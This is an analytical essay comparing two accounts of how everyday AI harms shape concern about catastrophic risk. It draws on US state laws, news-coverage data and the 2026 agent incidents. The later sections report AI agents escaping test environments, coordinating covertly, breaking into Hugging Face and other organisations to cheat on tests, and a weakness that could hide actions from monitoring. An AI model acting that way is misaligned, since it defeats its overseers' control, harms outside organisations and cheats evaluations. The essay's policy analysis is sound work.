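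Data centres illustrate the first half of the familiarity claim. A concrete local problem turned general unease about AI into votes within a year, without anybody dying. There is less evidence for the second half, that voters extend their concern to catastrophic risks. Someone who objects to a data centre because of their electricity bill may be satisfied if the company builds it in another county or pays for its own power.

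We can't tell from the exit polls whether voters gave AI higher priority after June, because The Argument asked them to name their top issues and CBS News asked how much data centres mattered. The Argument could usefully repeat its question now and ask people who name AI which of its dangers worry them. If any increase came from people worried about water and electricity, AI would have become more salient but catastrophic risk would not.

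## How laws and news coverage describe AI risk

Few American voters name AI among their top issues, but state legislatures have passed hundreds of laws about it since 2023. Most of these laws deal with everyday matters such as fake sexual images or the use of AI in hiring, and only a few deal with catastrophe. If the complacency claim is right, laws on everyday harms should have multiplied while those on the worst harms stalled or grew weaker. If the familiarity claim is right, laws on everyday harms should have supplied votes, sponsors or legal tools for laws on catastrophe.

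### What state AI laws cover

MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counts 144 state AI laws in 2025, up from 99 in 2024. Of the 2025 laws, 67 restricted deepfakes. *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026) sorts 276 laws from 2023 to 2025 by subject, with some laws under several subjects. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) covers the first six months of 2026. In the table, *frontier* laws are those requiring developers of the most capable AI models to manage catastrophic risk.

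| Subject | Laws | Period | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | 69 of 276 | 2023–2025 | Hayden |
| Automated decisions, for instance in hiring, insurance and housing | 26 of 276 | 2023–2025 | Hayden |
| Chatbots | 10 of 276 | 2023–2025 | Hayden |
| Deepfakes | 67 of 144 | 2025 | MultiState |
| Frontier models | 2 of 159 | 2025 | Brennen |
| Companion chatbots | 14 of 109 | January–June 2026 | Brennen |
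| Frontier models | 0 of 109 | January–June 2026 | Brennen |

The last row leaves out a Connecticut law that protects whistleblowers at frontier companies but doesn't make the companies assess any risks.

Laws against AI fraud are hard to count because fraud was already a crime. Hayden points out that many consumer protection laws only clarify that illegal acts are still illegal when done with AI. Laws about children are split between the chatbot and deepfake categories. PYMNTS reports that fake sexual images and child sexual abuse material were the two biggest targets of state bills in 2025.

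The totals depend on what each tracker counts as an AI law. For 2025, MultiState counts 144 and Brennen 159, while the Consumer Federation of America (2025) cites a Vanderbilt University database that already listed 219 by August. The share of frontier laws is more informative than the totals, and it was under 2 per cent on any of these counts.

But comparing 67 deepfake laws with two frontier laws exaggerates how much legislators neglect catastrophe. Each state that wants to punish people who make fake sexual images generally needs its own statute. Only a few companies build frontier models, and one large state can influence all of them, so two laws could cover most of the industry. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), OpenAI describes this influence as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market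 follows.

Many laws on everyday harms also require little of AI companies. Hayden found that only 33 of the 276 laws, or 12 per cent, contained rules specifically for developers or deployers of AI. Another 43 were budget laws, which funded university courses and wildfire forecasting, among other things. The number of AI laws is therefore a poor measure of precaution, because many of them restrain nobody.

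States passed laws on everyday AI harms before laws on frontier AI, as both claims assume. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) lists five states that had laws on election deepfakes before 2024, including California, Texas and Minnesota. No state had a law on frontier AI until September 2025.

### California's veto and what followed

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill about "critical harms" such as mass casualties from AI-assisted weapons or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat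 to public safety.

Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

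Newsom's message is the best textual evidence that laws on everyday harms took the place of a law on catastrophe. He began by praising bills on "current, rapidly evolving risks", such as deepfakes and misinformation, and ended by noting that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days. A reader could easily conclude that California had dealt with the real dangers and could leave the hypothetical ones for later.

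Newsom, however, did not argue that success with deepfakes made a disaster less likely. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He did worry about complacency, but he expected it to come from SB 1047, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security".

Newsom's demand for evidence is a more serious obstacle to laws on catastrophic risk. Legislators can point to victims of deepfakes, but no AI-designed pandemic has happened. If they could regulate only harms that had already occurred, they would regulate small harms first and might regulate irreparable ones too late. Tests of what models can do are another kind of evidence, and his call for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI capabilities seems to allow for them. His standard would therefore delay a law on catastrophic risk but not rule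 it out.

Newsom may also have had ordinary political reasons for the veto. Much of Silicon Valley opposed the bill, and he noted in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. He could have vetoed the bill to keep those companies happy without becoming any less worried about catastrophe.

A report on AI policy commissioned by Newsom warned of "irreversible harms" in June 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes California's next bill, SB 53, as an attempt to turn the report's recommendations into law. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, ending a delay of exactly a year.

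SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also report serious incidents, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). The law protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down.

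Legislators also weakened the duties in SB 53 while they were writing it. An early California Assembly committee analysis describes a duty, starting in 2030, to have outside auditors check whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The final law has no such duty. But legislators widened the definition of catastrophe, which required death or serious injury to more than 100 people in the early version and more than 50 in a later analysis.

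New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, follows a similar model. Large developers must "describe in detail" how they will test whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk through misuse or loss of control. They must also report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois legislators then revived the audit requirement that California had dropped. Their bill, SB 315, had passed the legislature by July 2026 and would require yearly audits by outside firms from 2028. Engine reports that OpenAI endorsed it after opposing similar bills.

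Two other California bills deal mainly with who checks AI companies. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify that a developer met safety standards, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors. These auditors could examine hiring tools as well as frontier models, so the bill is one of the few proposals that could build expertise in both everyday and catastrophic harms. Virginia legislators have also proposed bills on "independent verification organizations", according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

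| Measure | Outcome | What counts as catastrophe | Main tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed, September 2024 | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage in certain kinds of attack | Safety plans, shutdown ability, liability |
| SB 53 (California) | Signed, September 2025 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | Published frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection, fines |
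| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed, December 2025 | Severe harm from misuse or loss of control | Published frameworks, incident reports, fines |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Passed the legislature by July 2026 | Similar approach to California and New York | The same, plus yearly outside audits |
| Take It Down Act (federal) | Signed, May 2025 | None (it covers intimate images) | Criminal penalties, removal of images |

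These laws didn't get steadily weaker, as we would expect if the complacency claim were true. The biggest weakening was from SB 1047 to SB 53, and Illinois then moved somewhat back toward stricter rules.

### What the law calls a catastrophe

Lawmakers who dealt with everyday harms evidently addressed catastrophe too, because SB 53 defines it in detail. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, which defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to harm above the thresholds in the table. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

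The thresholds are low compared with those in other work on catastrophic risk. California's threshold is 20,000 times lower for deaths than the one in the Delphi study of 272 experts, even before counting injuries, and 100 times lower for losses. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, and societies recover from such crashes. A low threshold helps prevention because developers have to plan for accidents well before they become irreparable. But a law that covers these smaller disasters doesn't prove that legislators were thinking about human extinction.

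To count as a catastrophe under SB 53, the harm must also come from one incident. The AI-related fraud losses that Americans reported to the FBI for 2025 were not far below California's $1 billion threshold, but even if they doubled, they wouldn't qualify, because they come from thousands of separate complaints. The law therefore excludes accumulative risk. It treats everyday harms and catastrophes as different in kind and doesn't cover how one could lead to the other.

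Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that SB 53 also excludes risks from already public information and from lawful activity by the federal government. The second exclusion leaves out some possible military uses. The word "foreseeable" also limits how well the law addresses tail risk, because a developer has no duty to prepare for a danger that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

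These laws mostly use the tools of ordinary regulation, and in some ways milder ones. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, whereas a company must get a regulator's approval before selling a new medicine. SB 53 resembles the rules for companies that sell shares, which must disclose their risks truthfully but can still take them. Each developer writes its own framework and decides how much risk to accept, so it could obey the law and still run a risk that most people would find intolerable.

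The fines are small too. The maximum fine for each violation of SB 53 is $1 million, a thousandth of the property damage that counts as a catastrophe. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that the law applies only to companies that make at least $500 million a year, so that fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a company's annual revenue. The fine is for breaking the rules on frameworks and reports, though, and people harmed in a disaster could sue for much more.

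This is a fairly clear case of normalization, since legislators took the possibility of catastrophe seriously and then applied ordinary rules to it. Whether it is also complacent depends on what the disclosures lead to. Transparency is a sensible first step if regulators use what they learn to write stricter rules, and Illinois's audits are a small sign that they may. Stopping at transparency would be a mistake, because a published framework does nothing for people after an irreparable harm.

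### Votes, sponsors and tools

Laws on deepfakes could come before laws on catastrophe simply because they are easier to write, so the order alone is not enough to establish the familiarity claim.

The claim has the least support in legislators' votes. Protecting children from chatbots has become popular in both parties. Brennen reports that six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control passed laws on companion chatbots or similar systems in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, bills on frontier AI advanced only in Democratic states. If experience with chatbots makes legislators more willing to act on catastrophic risk, it hasn't yet done so among the Republicans who voted for chatbot laws.

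Bills on everyday harms and bills on catastrophic risk overlap more in their sponsors. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Senate, had earlier sponsored a law to limit addictive social media feeds for children. In Congress, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 to make developers put advanced AI through a federal testing programme, and a month later introduced another to keep children away from AI companions. Legislators can hold both concerns at once, but these cases don't show that one concern led to the other, because a politician who distrusts technology companies has reason to support both kinds of bill from the start.

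Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, linked catastrophic risk to present threats. He told KQED that SB 1047 was about "harms that people are trying to perpetrate today" and that AI could make those harms easier to cause. But his examples were shutting down the electric grid and building a chemical weapon, not scams or fake videos. He was appealing to what people already know about terrorists and criminals rather than what they have learnt from living with AI.

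According to CalMatters, SB 53's supporters included the Service Employees International Union, a group that campaigns for oversight of technology companies, and groups that fear AI could go rogue. This looks like the coalition the familiarity claim predicts, in which people with nearer worries help to pass a law about distant ones. But the union may have joined for other reasons, such as the law's protection for whistleblowers.

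Deepfake laws and frontier AI laws use legal tools that have little in common. A typical deepfake law punishes the person who makes or shares an image, or requires a website to take it down. Both remedies come after the harm and would be of no use against an engineered pathogen. Frontier AI laws instead require a company to assess its own product before any harm occurs.

Chatbot laws are closer, because they put duties on the companies that run the systems. Brennen describes a pending California bill that would extend the state's chatbot law by requiring companies to assess risks before release. Frontier developers in California already had to assess their models, so lawmakers may have taken an idea meant for catastrophic risk and applied it to everyday harm. That would be the opposite of what the familiarity claim predicts, but it could still help, because regulators who examine hundreds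 of chatbot assessments would get practice at spotting a careless one.

One type of liability rule could apply to AI harms of almost any size. Hayden mentions laws, including one in Utah and one in California, that stop a company from escaping liability for harm to consumers by arguing that its AI acted autonomously. Most cases will be minor, such as a chatbot giving a customer false information, but the same principle would matter far more if an autonomous agent damaged a hospital's computers.

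Politics explains the later frontier laws at least as well as experience of small harms such as scams does. New York University's *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) finds that the Trump administration's push for a moratorium on state AI laws "appears to have kick-started" efforts in Democratic states, including the RAISE Act. The passage of the first frontier laws may also have encouraged lawmakers to imitate them. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* reports that policymakers increased their scrutiny of frontier models after governors signed those laws.

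There is also little sign that everyday laws crowded out laws on catastrophe. Legislatures passed more deepfake laws than frontier laws in 2025, but they also passed the first two frontier laws that year. Narrow laws did displace broad ones on algorithmic discrimination. Brennen and colleagues report that all of the dozens of comprehensive bills on the subject failed in 2025, and Colorado, which had passed such a law in 2024, heavily cut it back in 2026. Discrimination is an everyday harm, and laws against it did worse than laws against catastrophe. Legislators seem to care more about keeping a law narrow than about whether the harm it addresses is small or large, and a frontier law that covers a handful of companies is narrow.

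### Congress and the White House

Federal law fits the complacency claim better. In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. Websites must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. By July 2026 Congress had not passed a comparable law on frontier models.

Some people supported action on everyday AI harms but opposed it on larger ones. The Republican senator Ted Cruz sponsored the Take It Down Act and then backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium would probably have blocked laws like SB 53, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill on 1 July 2025.

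In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state laws that he considered too burdensome. Brennen reports that the order listed child safety and data centre infrastructure among the areas the federal government should leave to the states. Hayden notes that the administration has used the RAISE Act as an example of a harmful state law. A legislator who knew of both would have concluded that regulating catastrophic risk was more likely to cause conflict with the federal government than protecting children from chatbots. The order can't cancel state laws, since that generally takes an act of Congress, but Brennen thinks it may have helped shift states towards child safety and data centres in 2026.

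This is close to what the complacency claim predicts, but the reason is different. The administration argues that a patchwork of state laws threatens innovation and national security, not that society has coped with AI so far. Brennen adds that the administration has itself restricted or delayed the release of some leading models on national security grounds. It therefore isn't treating AI as an ordinary product, even if it objects to New York's attempts at regulation.

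Federal proposals also give special treatment to laws against everyday harms. Hayden describes a draft bill by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn that would set national AI rules but let states pass stronger protections for children and consumers. States might not be allowed to pass stronger protections against catastrophe.

Transcripts of congressional hearings would better show how legislators reason, but the available counts cover only who spoke. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI-related witnesses rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025. Industry's share rose from 13 to 37 per cent, making companies the largest group, while academics' share fell to 15 per cent. Company witnesses may well steer hearings away from strict rules, but some company heads have also warned about catastrophe more forcefully than most professors. Testing the two claims would require recording how often each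 legislator mentioned everyday harms and catastrophe, and whether legislators who dealt with scams or chatbots later changed how they talked about larger risks.

### What the news reports

News coverage could affect both voters and legislators, and most of it is about present harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to find articles that described harms from AI and summarise each harm in a sentence, which produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers then sorted a random sample of 1,060 summaries by hand.

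Existential risk accounted for 38 of the 1,060, or 3.6 per cent. Given the sample size, the true share is probably between about 2.5 and 4.7 per cent. The table compares it with some other categories.

| Category | Share of harms in the sample |
|---|---|
| Economic risks, such as lost jobs | 13.2% |
| Deception and manipulation | 9.4% |
| Privacy | 6.8% |
| Existential risks | 3.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 3.5% |
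| Political uses, such as election misinformation | 3.5% |
| Sexual content | 0.7% |
| Harm to children | 0.2% |

The figure of 3.6 per cent makes existential risk look more neglected than it was. It ranked eighth among the researchers' 30 categories of harm, and an average category would get about 3.3 per cent. Existential risk appeared slightly more often than discrimination or election misinformation, which few people would call neglected.

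Existential risk also appeared in a larger share of articles than of harms, because an article lists about three harms on average. Allaham and colleagues had GPT-4o sort all the remaining harms and found existential risk in 7.2 per cent of articles. That figure is probably somewhat too high. On the hand-sorted sample, the model found 95 per cent of the existential harms, but a quarter of those it labelled existential belonged in other categories. At that rate it would overcount existential harms by about 27 per cent, so the true share of articles may be nearer 6 per cent. The published instructions to the model also define existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently through a copying mistake, and this may have made the sorting less accurate.

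Neither percentage covers all catastrophic risk. Allaham and colleagues classified loss of control and threats to humanity as existential risk, but put chatbots that explain how to build chemical or biological weapons under content safety, along with hate speech and pornography. An article about an AI-designed pathogen might not count as existential risk. The sample also left out paywalled articles, including much of what some large newspapers publish.

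Allaham and colleagues conclude that news coverage focused more on present, tangible harms than on public figures' warnings about superintelligence. This fits both claims, because both assume the public hears mostly about everyday harms. They differ over what happens to coverage of catastrophe as those harms accumulate, which the study can't show because it combines almost three years of news into one figure. Splitting the same articles by month would show whether existential risk's share of coverage rose or fell. Because people can't be reassured by successes they never hear about, it would also help to know how many stories about a harm mention that someone dealt with it.

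News coverage doesn't seem to determine what legislators do. Sexual content and harm to children together made up under 1 per cent of the harms in the news sample, yet they were the biggest targets of state bills in 2025. The comparison is loose, because the news sample is international and ends before several widely reported lawsuits over teenagers and chatbots. Still, a fake sexual image has an obvious victim and an offender, and legislators can extend an existing crime to cover it. Lost jobs received far more coverage but are much harder to legislate against. Catastrophic risk is also harder to legislate against, and would be even if nobody had become complacent about it.

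More coverage of existential risk also did not lead to more laws where one would expect them. Democratic states passed the frontier laws, although right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 per cent of their articles on AI harms, compared with 6.8 per cent for left-leaning ones.

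## How companies and governments responded to the agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly broke out of test environments or got into other organisations' computers, but caused no disaster. Companies and governments could treat these incidents as routine faults or as warnings. They would make routine repairs and grow less alarmed if the complacency claim is right, and would do more than fix the particular faults if the familiarity claim is right.

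The familiarity claim has an easier test with agent incidents than with scams or fake videos. An agent escaping from a test environment is already a small loss of control, so people don't have to generalise far to worry about a large one.

### Anthropic's change of policy in February

Anthropic loosened its precautions before most of the incidents. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it will manage increasingly dangerous models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

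Three years of releases without a catastrophe may have made the pledge easier to drop, but competition better explains why the company made a pause depend on its lead. A company that had simply stopped believing in catastrophe would have no reason to add that condition. In the game-theoretic model, developers who fear a disaster race anyway because second place is worth so little. Under the test that Barkett and colleagues propose, a more permissive policy tied to what rivals do is a sign of drifting standards, so standards may drift even if nobody feels reassured.

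### From a crashed server to Hugging Face

The largest incident began as a series of smaller ones, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In May and June, agents in training got around the barriers that isolated them, left messages for one another on an internal OpenAI service and reached the internet. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. Security staff closed a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly to find a way to cheat on one of the tests.

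Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days in total at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents were involved.

OpenAI's handling of the July crash is the best evidence of normalization in the sequence. The company repaired the damage and carried on without understanding that agents had been cooperating to get around its controls. This was partly a failure of internal communication, because the leaders who dealt with the crash did not know about the agents' message board or how much it mattered.

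False assurance probably contributed too. OpenAI had tested the barriers and apparently trusted them enough to run the evaluation without monitoring tools it already used elsewhere. It now estimates that its current tools would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

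Other companies soon reported similar cases. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the main ones. After reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. Meta's Muse model hacked a company after a mistake in a test setup gave it internet access. Google's Gemini hacked three companies, in one case by guessing passwords.

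An OpenAI agent also got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs that case from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

### How long disclosure took

The table gives the dates of each event, its disclosure and the next broader action, using Australian dates for Medicare. It also includes a case described in AI Central's *Profitable Panic*, in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Companies may have told some of the affected organisations privately before the dates shown.

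| Incident | Event | Company knew | Disclosure | Delay from event | Next broader action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 8–10 days | Partial training pause, announced 18 August |
| OpenAI, Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 83 days | Australian plan for an AI regulator, 10 November |
| Anthropic, three organisations | April–July | Unclear | 30 July | Up to four months | Partial pause, public by 1 September |
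| Meta, one company | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google, three companies | May | Unclear | 18 September | About four months | Unclear |
| Anthropic, Philadelphia police | July | 28 September | 7 October | Over two months | Unclear |

Much of the delay came from companies not noticing what their agents had done, so the time between noticing and disclosing is a better measure of their willingness to disclose. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI waited at least 29 days in the Medicare case, where the victim didn't know what had happened. Google disclosed its cases only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Companies seem to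 disclose faster when somebody else already knows, though there are too few cases to be sure.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government about a breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). His office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice it and at least 29 more to report it, and the government took another nine to pass the news on. OpenAI had emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and staff found the email about a day and a half later.

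The first part of the delay is understandable because OpenAI was searching through billions of agent runs at the time. The second part is harder to excuse because OpenAI's security team had already known about the breach for weeks when Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September. It isn't clear whether Altman knew. At a parliamentary hearing in October, the company admitted that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

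### Fault or warning

Many early reactions were calm. Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent by OpenAI, and Fortune (2026) explained that the agents were "just completing a task". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objected to the word "rogue" because it makes software sound like a person. This is a fair point about language, but the absence of malice isn't very reassuring, because many people who worry about losing control of AI have in mind a system that does serious harm while pursuing an ordinary goal.

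By late August, OpenAI was calling the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. This was surprisingly alarming language, since companies usually have an interest in stressing that they contained an incident. OpenAI instead described what the near-miss research would call a disaster that almost happened. One of the outside investigators went further, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack might be the last such warning we get.

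AI Central, a sceptical blog, argues that each incident "deflated" on closer inspection. For example, a spam filter caught the false murder tip, and the OpenAI agents that interfered with Wikipedia's systems changed nothing visible to readers. The blog also suggests that AI companies may benefit from sounding alarmed, because warning about a model also advertises its power. This is a reason to examine the companies' actions as well as their statements.

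OpenAI did much more than repair the weaknesses that the agents had used. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. If staff can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a severe alert, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible, because the agents had kept attacking other systems rather than give up. These changes fit the familiarity claim, but they all deal with agents and wouldn't stop a person from using AI to design a pathogen.

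The pause that OpenAI announced on 18 August covered only some of its training. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on the latest models it intended to release. On 26 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller ones had resumed, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Its commercial products kept running throughout.

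Anthropic at first saw no need for a similar pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins by its own models less than three weeks earlier. By 1 September, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had paused some of its work and had already resumed most of it. The models in its incidents had been running without their normal safeguards as part of a test, so the August statement may have been true of normal use. Even so, that statement is the closest any of these companies came to arguing complacently that existing defences were enough.

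### Slowing down when rivals might not

In September the companies began to talk about slowing down together. At a staff meeting, Altman discussed pausing voluntarily alongside rival developers, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down so safety measures could catch up. Anthropic also promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman promised to do the same.

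OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models that month, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. On 28 September it also halted the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns. This was probably the most expensive precaution of the period, because the finished model would earn no revenue until it was released.

Both companies say that competition limits how far they can slow down. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its pauses as costly decisions made without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Amodei rejects a full halt as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Mark Chen, a senior OpenAI executive, said the company would not "shoot ourselves in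 the foot" by falling far behind.

The companies' behaviour mostly supports their claim that competition left them no choice but to carry on. They described the danger publicly, made some sacrifices to reduce it, and asked for rules that would bind their competitors too. Still, we shouldn't take the claim entirely at face value, because it is more flattering than saying they stopped worrying. Competition better explains why the pauses after the Hugging Face attack were short, but normalization better explains why OpenAI's staff had repaired the crashed service and restarted the tests before the attack.

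### Washington and Canberra

The American government mostly chose voluntary measures. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a White House accord that Trump called "morally binding" but that has no enforcement mechanism. The same day, according to the Associated Press, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, having already rejected a slowdown.

AI Central reports that the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic around the time of the accord, and that senators from both parties introduced a bill on accountability for AI agents. Three days before the accord, the AI critic Gary Marcus had complained that the administration "hasn't done a thing" (Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*), a criticism that soon looked too harsh.

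On 16 October, three American agencies also published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which capable agents take significant actions nobody told them to take. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* explains that the guidance separates these from attacks by outsiders who manipulate an agent. The distinction is a small step against normalization, because an organisation with a separate category for loss of control is less likely to record it as an ordinary software fault.

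The accord may have had some effect despite being voluntary. OpenAI cited the accord in November when it signed agreements with four outside organisations, including METR, to assess its models and safeguards. But thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of Altman's September promise, because the assessors get only the access each evaluation needs rather than the access employees have.

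Australia went much further. On 10 November its government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It plans mandatory safety standards, compulsory incident reporting, and a regulator that can independently test models and impose penalties. It will also consider criminal penalties for companies that fail to prevent serious misconduct by their AI.

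Albanese called the breach itself minor. This largely harmless incident led his government to propose an institution that could also deal with severe risks, which is what the familiarity claim predicts. No other evidence in this dispute supports that claim as directly. But the government doesn't plan to introduce the legislation until 2027, and OpenAI is unlikely to face any penalty for the breach. Information Age also reports that the incident gave the government "more fuel" for an AI safety law, which suggests that ministers already wanted one. They may have been reacting to the slow disclosure as much as to the danger.

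The contrast between the two countries suggests that incidents alone don't determine how governments respond. American agencies and politicians knew about more incidents, including much more serious ones, but took fewer binding measures. Australia has no leading AI developer to hold back, so strict rules set it back less in the AI race that Trump wants to win.

### October to early December

The training pauses did not last. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, 11 days after it had stopped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company did not announce this until 23 October. During the pause, it used teams of agents to attack its own barriers, fixed the weaknesses they found and restricted internet access.

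That was more thorough than the repairs of early July, but outsiders haven't confirmed that it was enough. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its products' safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

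On 17 November, seven weeks after halting GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. A sensible company and a complacent one would both restart eventually, so ending a pause after repairs isn't evidence of either good sense or complacency. Pauses that got shorter as the incidents got more serious would be more worrying. OpenAI's second pause was slightly shorter than its first, but it covered more of the company's work and followed a less serious break-out.

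On 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic would delay the initial training of its latest model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if safety work was not far enough along. He said the decision was not due to a specific incident, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This makes the delay better evidence of lasting concern than a pause to fix a particular fault would be.

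The delay is small compared with how quickly Anthropic is moving, though. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Anthropic made no progress at all for six weeks and otherwise kept up that speed, it would still advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as it did at the old speed:

2 × 46/52 ≈ 1.8

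The delay also doesn't seem to have frightened investors. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and they rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. A one-day rise can have many causes, but this one doesn't support the idea that share prices fall whenever companies take precautions.

Staff at both companies remained worried. In November, employees told Axios that some unreleased models were more capable and harder to control. They said the companies were discussing whether to keep future models in-house or stop training more advanced ones. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which relays the Axios report, adds that neither company had announced a general halt.

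News coverage also continued. Science and Culture's *Legal Liability for the AI Geniuses?* (2026) collects October stories about unauthorised agents in American bank accounts and about an employee's personal agent that ran on a Pentagon network for two months. Some later stories covered very small events. For example, the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reported OpenAI's disclosure on 18 November that an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing emails secretly but had never run them.

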